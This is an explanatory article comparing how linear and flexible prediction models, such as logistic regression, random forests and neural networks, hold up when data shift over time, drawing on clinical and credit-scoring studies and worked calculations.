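# Linear and flexible prediction models when data change over time

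## Changing data and what they do to a fixed model

A prediction model is a formula that turns inputs (measured facts about a case) into a prediction, such as the probability that a patient will die. Analysts fit the formula to past cases with known outcomes, and other people then use it on later cases. Temporal shift is any difference between the data used to fit the formula and the later data. Some models are simple weighted sums, and others, such as neural networks, are far more flexible. Anyone choosing between the two kinds would want to know which loses more accuracy as the data change.

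Heart surgery is a well-documented example. The logistic EuroSCORE gives the probability that a patient will die in hospital after a heart operation. Its developers fitted it to data from 13,302 patients in eight European countries. *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models* dates the data to September to December 1995. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) checked the formula against 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Over those ten years mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end the formula predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula still separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before.

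The average result of a fixed formula can rise only if its inputs change, and here they did. Mean age rose from 64.6 to 67.2 years, and the share of operations that were coronary bypass alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2% (*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery*). Meanwhile, the underlying risk of surgery was falling, and the formula did not adjust for that. A replacement, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012, with data from 22,381 patients (*Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*).

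### Which part of the distribution moves

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Researchers name a data shift after what changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, uses the same three categories of shift as the medical literature.

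Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Covariate shift also affects an image classifier when people start photographing different scenes but would still give any particular picture the same label.

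Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) describes a pneumonia model that works well until flu season, when pneumonia becomes more common but its symptoms stay much the same. Label shift also affects a program that sorts scientific papers by subject if one field grows faster than the others while the papers within each field remain similar. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it is reasonable to assume label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. Label shift does change P(Y|X), but only because the outcome's frequency changes. In the example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times.

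Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Under the strict definition, P(X) also stays constant. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a certain patchy pattern on a chest X-ray, which pointed to bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might point to COVID-19 afterwards. Similarly, the same words in an online product review may start to go with a different star rating as customers' habits change.

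Real shifts mix all of these. Butler and colleagues judge joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare", and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) works with a type of shift that includes both covariate and label shift, partly because critics have found either assumption too narrow on its own. EuroSCORE is also a mixture, since patients became older (a change in P(X)) but deaths still fell, which points to a change in P(Y|X).

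An input that nobody recorded can produce concept shift even when nothing about the disease has changed. Call the missing variable U. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X)$$

and if U becomes more or less common among patients with given inputs, the left side moves although P(Y|X,U) is constant. Frailty would be an example in a table that has only age and diagnosis. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) blames missing variables and hidden confounders for the prevalence of such shifts in tabular data, the usual material of hospital models. In images they are rarer, because human labels are consistent from one picture to the next.

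### Gradual, abrupt and seasonal change

EuroSCORE drifted over a decade. Ageing populations and new treatments cause slow changes of this sort. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists cholesterol-lowering statins as a cause of miscalibration in models of heart disease. The clinical effect can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 to data from 2017–2019 (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). With the alarm set at 10% risk, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases in every 100 patients than it had in 2008–2010, and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 patients without sepsis.

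Abrupt change leaves less time to react. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis model after nurses complained of too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the rise came from cancelled operations, which left hospitals with fewer but sicker patients. However, the number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the count shows a sudden change in the model's output but not how many of the new alerts were wrong.

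Changes in technology can be just as sudden, as when a hospital adopts new diagnosis codes or a laboratory replaces an assay, but they do not always matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that the data shifted when one hospital changed how often it ran certain blood tests, but that monitoring detected no shift when two other hospitals moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

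Seasonal change reverses itself. A pneumonia model whose predictions are too low in January may be accurate again in June, so someone who checks it on a few months of data can mistake a seasonal change for a trend, or miss the change.

### Linear and flexible models

A linear model computes a weighted sum of a fixed set of inputs. Logistic regression, the usual case for yes-or-no outcomes, sets the log-odds of the event equal to that sum and converts the result into a probability p:

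$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

One more year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds at 40 as at 80, with or without diabetes, unless the model includes a term such as age squared or age times diabetes.

A flexible model gets its curves and interactions from the data. Three types recur in the comparisons:

- A random forest grows many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, on random resamples of the training data, and averages their predictions.
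- Boosted trees are many small trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and their outputs add up to the prediction.
- A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each, and the last layer gives the probability.

### Measuring the ranking and the probabilities

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities, as EuroSCORE did. Poor ranking and wrong probabilities are detected by different measures. Suppose a test set has n cases, where case i has outcome y<sub>i</sub> (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and predicted probability p<sub>i</sub>.

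Discrimination is the quality of the ranking. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with the event gets a higher score than a random case without it:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_i>p_j\mid y_i=1,\;y_j=0)$$

Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* relies on the AUROC because it does not depend on how common the event is or which alarm threshold is chosen. It does depend on case mix, since similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart-disease models on new data in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, with about a third of the fall due to the patients being more alike. A lower AUROC therefore does not prove that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

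Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It matters wherever a decision depends on a threshold. If doctors offer a biopsy when the predicted risk of cancer is at least 10%, a model that overstates the risk leads to many needless biopsies.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so it reflects ranking and calibration together, and lower is better:

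$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the true event rate π, without distinguishing between them, scores π(1−π), which is 0.09 at a rate of 10% and 0.0475 at 5%. The score can therefore fall over the years just because the event has become rarer.

For the expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts cases into B groups by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency:

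$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\bigr|$$

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in group b, and bars mark averages over that group. The result depends on how the cases are grouped, and errors in opposite directions within one group cancel out.

The ECE has no sign, so it cannot tell a model that predicts too high from one that predicts too low. The calibration intercept and slope can. The analyst fits a small logistic regression of the real outcomes on the model's own log-odds:

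$$\ln\frac{P(y_i=1)}{1-P(y_i=1)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The slope is b. Analysts usually estimate the intercept, a, with b fixed at 1. Ideally, a = 0 and b = 1. Predictions are too low overall if the intercept is positive and too high if it is negative. They are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and too moderate if it is above 1, as *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates with calibration curves. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to an actual 25%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of COVID-19 deaths with a pooled slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients.

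*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model refitted every week with one that was never refitted. Without refitting, the Brier score was only slightly higher, at 0.123 instead of 0.113, but the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.052 and the intercept from 0.034 to 0.321. On the usual sign convention, an intercept of 0.321 means that the real odds of admission were about 1.38 times the predicted odds.

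### When the event becomes half as common

Label shift is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated while 10% of patients have the event, and the rate then falls to 5%. Patients with the event look as they did before, and so do patients without it. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

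The first factor on the right is constant under label shift. The second falls from 10/90 (1/9) to 5/95 (1/19), so the old model's odds are too high by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.11, for every patient. A predicted probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and dividing by 2.11 gives odds of 0.118, or a probability of about 10.6%. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is 15% or higher would treat this patient based on the old figure but not the correct one.

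The AUROC is unchanged because it compares the scores of patients with and without the event, and the distribution of scores within each group is the same as before. The calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept drops from 0 to −ln 2.11, about −0.75, so subtracting 0.75 from every predicted log-odds could recalibrate the model. Without recalibration, the average prediction falls a little because fewer high-scoring patients arrive, but it stays above 5% unless the model separates the two groups perfectly. In an outbreak, the event becomes more common, so the intercept rises and the old probabilities are too low. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) opens with this situation.

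### Rate of decline and later accuracy

Whatever the measure, a model that "holds up better" can be the one that loses less accuracy or the one that is more accurate on the later data. These can be different models, because a model that starts out much more accurate can lose more accuracy and still be the more accurate of the two.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026) provide a clear example in *Drift Happens*, though they compare only neural networks and do not include logistic regression. They trained 21 networks to sort yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors by sex, using all portraits up to a given year, and tested them on every later year up to 2013. Averaged over all cut-off years, a large convolutional network (a type that builds its features from small patches of the image) lost 13.7 percentage points of accuracy between its own period and later ones, while a small network with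 no such structure lost only 7.1 points. The convolutional network was still more accurate on later portraits, falling from about 93% to 79.0%, while the small one fell from about 69% to 62.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the small network had little accuracy to lose. (The paper's text at one point gives 62.3% as the small network's starting figure, but the results table lists it as the later one.)

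A model that starts out more accurate can also lose its lead as the data change. Holzinger and Colletti trained other networks to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and measured their squared error, weighting each star level equally. On average over the training cut-offs, the error of a small recurrent network, which processes a review word by word, grew by 0.116 on later reviews, against 0.075 for a small network that ignores word order. The recurrent network was still more accurate on those reviews, with an error of 0.797 against 0.841. But when the training data stopped in the first half of 2014, the recurrent network's error started 0.117 lower than the other's and grew by 0.167 more, ending higher at 1.073 against 1.023.

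## How linear and flexible models behave on data unlike their training data

Covariate shift does not change the relation between inputs and outcome, so a model that captured this relation exactly would stay correct. Real models can still lose accuracy, for two main reasons. A model that is too simple can only approximate the relation, and an approximation that suited the old inputs may not suit the new ones. Some new inputs may also lie outside the range of the training data, where predictions depend heavily on the model's form.

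### When the best fit depends on the inputs

Suppose the outcome is exactly the square of a single input, y = x², and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. It is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

Suppose that all later inputs lie between 0.8 and 1. The line's error rises by about 50%, to about 0.0085, although the relation hasn't changed. A decision tree with very many splits would have an error near zero in both periods, because it approximates the curve separately in each narrow slice of the range. The best line for inputs from 0.8 to 1 is about 1.8x − 0.807, and its error there is only 0.000009.

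Statisticians call a model well specified if some setting of its coefficients reproduces the true relation, and misspecified if none does. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that the ordinary fit is the best choice for new inputs when the model is well specified and there is plenty of data. If the model is misspecified, the analyst should give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new ones.

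Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof of the well-specified case. Let p<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) be the probability of outcome y under coefficients θ, and let θ* be the true coefficients. Then at any input x

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\right]=D_{KL}\bigl(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\ge 0$$

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. So θ* has the highest expected log-likelihood at every x, and therefore on average over any mix of inputs. A misspecified model usually has no such θ. Fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse, and the best balance depends on how common each kind of input is.

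Linear models are more prone to this problem because they can represent fewer relations. But the problem comes from leaving out the curve, and an analyst who knows about the curve can add x² as an input and still have a linear model.

### Importance weighting and its cost

The correction that Shimodaira analysed is importance weighting. Each training case gets a weight equal to the density of its inputs in the new data divided by their density in the training data:

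$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The analyst then minimises the weighted sum of the losses. In the example, cases between 0.8 and 1 get a weight of 5 and all others get 0. The weighted fit is the better line, 1.8x − 0.807.

The price is a noisier estimate, since four cases in five no longer count. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on weighting schemes for small datasets, gives the standard formula for the effective sample size:

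$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals n if all weights are equal, and n/5 in the example.

Suppose each outcome also includes random noise with variance σ². If the true relation is a straight line, weighting has nothing to correct. On inputs from 0.8 to 1, noise in the estimated coefficients adds about 2.96σ²/n to the mean squared error of the ordinary line and 10σ²/n to that of the weighted one. If the true relation is x², the ordinary line's wrong shape adds another 0.0085 to its error. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, weighting then reduces the total error only above roughly 200 training cases. Shimodaira also found that the best weighting for moderate samples lies between none and full, and proposed choosing the weights with a version of an information criterion (a score that estimates the error on new data).

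With many inputs, weighting can make the effective sample too small to be useful. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) links the variance of the weighted loss to the average squared weight, and a large average squared weight means a small effective sample. If a yes-or-no input goes from 50% "yes" to 75%, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and the average squared weight is 1.25. For twenty independent inputs that each shift this way, the averages multiply to about 87, so 10,000 patients carry about as much information as 115. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) relates the same quantity to theoretical limits on a model's error on new data.

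A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, which adds some bias but reduces noise. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (Hou and Xia, 2026) uses capped weights to stabilise a flexible regression when a few weights would otherwise be enormous.

Weighting also requires a sample of the new inputs. A hospital that fits a model this year does not yet have data on next year's patients, so it can weight its training cases only after the shift has begun. If the new inputs never occurred in the training data, there are no cases to weight.

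### Theory for flexible models

A flexible model is closer to well specified, which suggests that covariate shift should harm it less. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, give this idea a precise form for models with a fixed number of coefficients. They proved that if such a model is well specified and the sample is large enough, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Up to a logarithmic factor, the error on new data is then at most proportional to

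$$\frac{\text{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

where the Fisher information matrices I<sub>S</sub> and I<sub>T</sub> measure how precisely the old and the new inputs would determine the coefficients. Ge and colleagues argue that the result is increasingly relevant because very large models can represent almost any relation.

However, the trace can be large, and it grows with the flexibility of the model. In least-squares regression, the noise in the coefficients adds about σ²/n times the trace to the mean squared error. For training inputs between 0 and 1, the trace works out as follows:

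| Model | New inputs 0 to 1 | New inputs 0.8 to 1 | New inputs 1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (2 coefficients) | 2 | 2.96 | 14 |
| Quadratic (3 coefficients) | 3 | 4.5 | 255 |

If the true relationship is a straight line, both models are well specified, but on inputs from 1 to 2 noise adds 18 times as much error to the quadratic's predictions as to the line's. If the true relationship is x², the quadratic is far better given enough data. With 1,000 cases and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, its error on those inputs is about 0.06, while the line's is above 1.3. Extra flexibility therefore helps if it captures a real pattern, but adding it only as a precaution can greatly increase error outside the training range.

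The theory is less tidy for models without a short, fixed list of coefficients, such as random forests and neural networks. Much of it concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a new case's similarity to the training cases and penalises functions that vary too sharply. Ge and colleagues cite a 2023 result that the unweighted version can be suboptimal even when the model is well specified. With a suitable penalty, the unweighted version is optimal if the density ratio has an upper limit. If the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite, a version with capped weights is optimal.

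Flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance if they produce only smooth curves and the true relation has a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extended Shimodaira's result to this case in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*. Like the straight line, unweighted kernel ridge regression approaches the best available approximation for the training inputs as the sample grows, and this may differ from the best one for the new inputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues add that extra capacity brings a model closer to being well specified, which fits earlier findings that very large networks are more robust to covariate shift.

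More recent work has mostly refined these conditions. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) cites a 2025 result on when a neural network fitted without weights still predicts accurately on new inputs. It also describes a 2026 method by Wang that sets the penalty in kernel ridge regression using pseudo-labels, which are a model's predictions used in place of the unknown outcomes of new cases. According to the paper, the best achievable accuracy with many inputs and several training sources remains largely unexplored. None of these results ranks linear and flexible models in general, and any that assume a limit on the density ratio do not cover inputs that never occurred in training.

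### Beyond the range of the training data

A linear model's predictions continue in a straight line beyond the range of its training data. In logistic regression the log-odds continue this way, so the probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a logistic regression model was trained only on patients aged 80 or younger, its predicted odds of death double with each decade of age, and it predicts a 20% risk for a particular 80-year-old. It would predict 33% for an otherwise similar patient of 90 and 50% for one of 100, without indicating that it had no data on patients that old. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes extrapolation by linear models as overly confident for this reason.

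A decision tree puts every case beyond its last split on an input into the same outermost group, so its prediction stays the same however far beyond the split the case is. In the same example, a tree would predict about 20% at ages 80, 90 and 100. It can still distinguish among the oldest patients by diagnosis or blood pressure, provided those inputs are within their usual range.

*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a random forest's prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes, so it can never be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. This limit caused problems in forecasts of corn yields, because some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. Boosted trees add up their outputs and can leave the range of the training outcomes, but their predictions also stay constant beyond the last split. In a comparison of models,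 *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) found that tree-based methods went wrong at the edges of the data, gradient boosting the most and random forests much less.

How a neural network behaves on data unlike its training data depends on its activation function, the simple nonlinear step after each layer. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost linear just outside the training range, and a straight line explained over 99% of their variation.

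ReLU networks therefore usually extrapolate curves badly. Xu and colleagues found that the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did well on linear functions, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When some inputs had only negative values in training, or one input never varied, the networks could extrapolate badly even though the true function was linear. A linear regression needs only enough variation to separate the effects of its inputs, so it can recover a linear relation from data on which a network would fail to learn it.

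*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a different pattern, in which a deep network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the inputs, such as the average death rate for a model of hospital deaths. The two findings are compatible, since a constant is a line with a slope of zero, but it is hard to tell in advance which behaviour a particular network will show.

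The squared curve shows how much depends on the truth. Take the models from before, all trained on inputs from 0 to 1, and test them on inputs from 1 to 2. The line continues as x − 1/6. The finely split tree predicts 1 everywhere. For comparison, imagine a ReLU network that fits the curve perfectly up to 1 and then continues at the slope it had there, as 2x − 1. The truth could go on as x², or it could level off at 1, as the effect of a drug does once a higher dose adds nothing. The mean squared errors are:

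| Model | Truth continues as x² | Truth stays at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 1.34 | 0.19 |
| Finely split tree | 2.53 | 0 |
| Idealised ReLU network | 0.20 | 1.33 |

The second column reverses the order of the first. Data from 0 to 1 cannot show which column applies, because the two true relations are identical there. The analyst cannot tell whether a linear or a flexible model is safer outside the training range without knowing something about how the relation continues, for example from physics or an earlier trial.

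In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) compared random forests and neural networks with linear regressions that used a single, well-chosen input. Within the range of the training data, the linear regressions had twice the average error of the flexible models. When the task required extrapolation, their average error was only 5% higher, and they were more accurate in about 40% of the tasks. The flexible models therefore lost most of their advantage, as the statistician David Hand's case for simple models would suggest. These were scientific prediction tasks, and the shifts were not changes over time.

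### Simulations with later patients

Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), in *Predictive performance of machine and statistical learning methods*, tested both kinds of model on real changes in patients' characteristics while holding fixed the relation between those characteristics and the outcome. They used Ontario hospital records. The heart attack data covered 9,484 patients from 1999–2001 and 7,000 from 2004–2005, with 33 inputs such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The heart failure data covered 8,240 and 7,608 patients, with 28 inputs.

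The comparison covered six methods. Three used trees: random forests, boosted trees and bagged trees, which are like random forests except that every split can use any input. The other three were forms of logistic regression. Lasso and ridge regression shrink the coefficients to reduce noise, and here they used only straight-line terms. Unpenalised logistic regression did not shrink the coefficients, but it included splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) for inputs such as age. It was therefore linear in its coefficients but could fit curves that the analysts had allowed for in advance.

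For each simulation, the researchers fitted one of the six methods to the real deaths in the earlier period. They used the fitted model to calculate a probability of death for every patient in both periods, and drew artificial outcomes from these probabilities. They then fitted all six methods to the earlier patients' artificial outcomes and tested them on the later patients. They did this 1,000 times, and repeated the whole procedure using each of the other methods to generate the outcomes. Because the same rule produced the outcomes in both periods, only the inputs could shift. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* cites this crossed design as a way to avoid the common flaw of simulating data in a way that favours one method.

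No method performed best in every case, but boosted trees and logistic regression with splines did well under most of the six models used to generate outcomes. When a form of logistic regression generated the outcomes, the spline model tended to have the lowest Brier score, and lasso and ridge matched it when one of them was the generating model. When boosted trees generated the outcomes, boosted trees and the spline model shared the lowest score. Random forests performed best only when random forests or bagged trees generated the outcomes. Bagged trees did poorly even on outcomes that bagged trees had generated, possibly because their trees are too similar to one another.

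The calibration results also favoured logistic regression. Among heart-attack patients, the lasso's calibration intercept was closer to zero than the spline model's under all six methods of generating outcomes. Boosted trees had intercepts very close to zero except when a random forest generated the outcomes. Bagged trees had the worst calibration slopes throughout.

Austin and colleagues tested the methods only on the later patients, so their simulations show which methods were more accurate on those patients, but not which lost more accuracy between the two periods. They also note that the periods were fairly similar and that the datasets were large with few inputs, so the results may not apply to bigger shifts or to small samples with many inputs. For patients outside the earlier range, the simulated outcomes depended on which fitted model generated them. A forest's predictions are constant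 beyond its last splits, so the simulated probability of the outcome levels off there, while with a lasso the log-odds continue in a straight line.

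## The argument that simple models last longer, and the replies

In the simulations by Austin and colleagues, only the inputs changed. If the relation between inputs and outcome also changes, a flexible model runs the further risk that the finer patterns it has learned may no longer hold. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) bases its case for simple models on this risk. Hand has long experience of credit scoring, in which banks predict who will fail to repay a loan. *Statistical Science* published his paper with four comments and a rejoinder.

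He argues that simple models achieve most of the accuracy any model can, and that the small remaining gain easily disappears when later data differ from the training data.

### How much accuracy a simple model captures

Hand illustrates the first claim with a regression in which every input has correlation τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with every other input. The share of the outcome's variance that d inputs leave unexplained is

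$$V(d)=1-\frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}$$

If each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other input, the first input explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third adds 4.2, because each new input largely repeats information in the earlier ones.

Stine (2006), in *Comment*, showed how easy it is to invent an example in which each added input helps more than the last. His four inputs are equally correlated with the outcome, but their errors cancel when all four are added up. One input explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and all four explain 100%. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that artificial examples can support any argument, but maintained that diminishing returns are the norm in real data.

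Hand's own evidence from real data came from ten randomly selected data sets. For each, he compared linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier from the 1930s, with the best published result he could find and with a default rule that puts every case in the most common class. The linear classifier achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over the default rule. On the Segmentation data set, the error rates were 76% for the default rule, 8.3% for the linear classifier and 1.4% for the best method, so the linear classifier achieved 91% of the best method's improvement.

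Jerome Friedman, a Stanford statistician and a pioneer of boosted trees, read the same figures differently in *Comment* (2006). He pointed out that the linear classifier made nearly six times as many errors as the best method on Segmentation, and at least 45% more in over half of the ten data sets. If a post office's software misreads twice as many zip codes, the post office has twice as much misdirected mail to handle. Friedman acknowledged that picking the best of many published results makes the flexible methods look better than they are. But error rates can also hide their advantages. A classifier needs only to put each case on the right side of a threshold, so better probabilities may not reduce its errors, even though they help anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

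Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supported Hand with results for very small decision trees on 15 data sets. The first level of splits usually added more accuracy than the second, but in four data sets the second added more. In one of these, accuracy rose from 52.2% with no splits to 66.1% with one level and 86.9% with two. Simple models often capture most of the achievable accuracy, but an analyst cannot count on this for a particular data set.

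### Why the remaining gain might disappear

Hand suspects that training data are unrepresentative of later cases more often than not. He argues that more effort is then wasted on a flexible model than on a simple one, because broad patterns are more likely to persist than fine ones. He presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it, and much of his case depends on it.

Mismatch can come from selection as well as from change over time. A bank finds out whether customers repay only if it lends to them, so its data leave out the applicants it rejected. Hand accepts that selection based on the recorded inputs does no harm if those inputs cover everything that predicts the outcome and the model is well specified, but he thinks it would take a brave person to claim that both conditions hold.

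Wrong labels also weaken the fine patterns. If 5% of the cases in each class have the wrong label, a true risk of 10% looks like 14% in the data, and a true risk of 90% like 86%. The relation is flatter and harder to estimate, especially in its details.

The definition of the outcome may also change. A bank that counts customers as defaulting after three months of missed payments may later decide that four months is more useful. A model tuned closely to the old definition has then learned some details that no longer matter. Hand adds that a simple model will not necessarily do better, since that depends on how the definitions differ.

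Analysts can manage some of this uncertainty with the cost curves Holte describes, which show a classifier's performance for every combination of error costs and event rates. This lets them compare two classifiers without knowing the actual costs or rates. Cost curves account for label shift but not for changes within a class, such as a new kind of defaulter, which Holte calls a challenge for future research.

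### The evidence from bank loans

Hand tested the argument about drift on 92,258 customers who took out unsecured 24-month loans from a major British bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The data had 17 inputs, and 8.86% of the customers were bad risks. He trained a linear discriminant and a single decision tree on the odd-numbered customers from 1 to 4,999, and tested them on the even-numbered customers from 2 to 60,000. He measured the error rate, weighted so that good and bad customers counted equally as groups.

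The tree was more accurate at first, and its lead did not clearly fade until around the 40,000th customer. But a bank has to wait 24 months to learn the outcome of every loan, and at the average rate of about 1,560 loans a month, some 37,500 more customers arrive in that time. The bank therefore could not have started using the tree until its lead was already fading.

The flexible model lost its advantage in the test, but Hand does not report that the linear model ever outperformed it. The evidence comes from one bank and one training sample, and he presents it as smoothed curves without margins of error. A single tree is also a weak representative of flexible models, since random forests and boosted trees are usually more accurate.

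In *Comment*, Ross Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring consultant, thought that the tree might eventually fall behind. He reported that the oldest training data are commonly three years old when a bank starts using a model, and that the bank may then keep the model for another three years or more. Practitioners tend to believe that main effects (the effect of each input on its own) are more stable than interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. They usually include an interaction only if they have reason to think it reflects something stable. They can often do this without losing much accuracy because many different weightings of the same inputs predict almost equally well, so they can choose a model that should be less sensitive to drift. Gayler gives no data on whether main effects are more stable.

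Drift can also ruin any kind of model. Stine helped a company predict which job applicants would succeed, and had to wait two years to see how earlier recruits turned out. By the time the company used the model, the economy had changed and different people were applying. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions the model relied on, which probably changed what the answers measured. The model was disappointing, and Stine doubted that any other would have worked.

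### When a learned pattern does more harm than good

A short calculation, meant only as an illustration, makes the dispute testable. Suppose that, apart from noise, the outcome at time t is

$$y=bx+g(t)\,h(x)$$

Here h(x) is a curve with mean zero and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with x, and g(t) is the strength of the curve at time t. The slope b and the distribution of x stay the same. The linear model leaves out the curve, which adds g(t)² to its mean squared error. The flexible model learned the curve at its original strength, g(0), and noise in that estimate adds a variance v. Its added error is

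$$\bigl(g(t)-g(0)\bigr)^2+v$$

For g(0) above zero, the flexible model is more accurate as long as

$$g(t)>\frac{g(0)^2+v}{2\,g(0)}$$

If v is zero, the threshold is half the original strength. If g(0) = 0.4 and v = 0.02, it is 0.225, or about 56% of the original strength. The added errors are then:

| Strength of the curve, g(t) | Linear model | Flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
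| 0.4 (training period) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

When the curve weakens from 0.4 to 0.3, the flexible model gets worse and the linear model gets better, but the flexible model's added error is still only a third of the linear model's. If the curve strengthens to 0.6, the linear model loses more accuracy.

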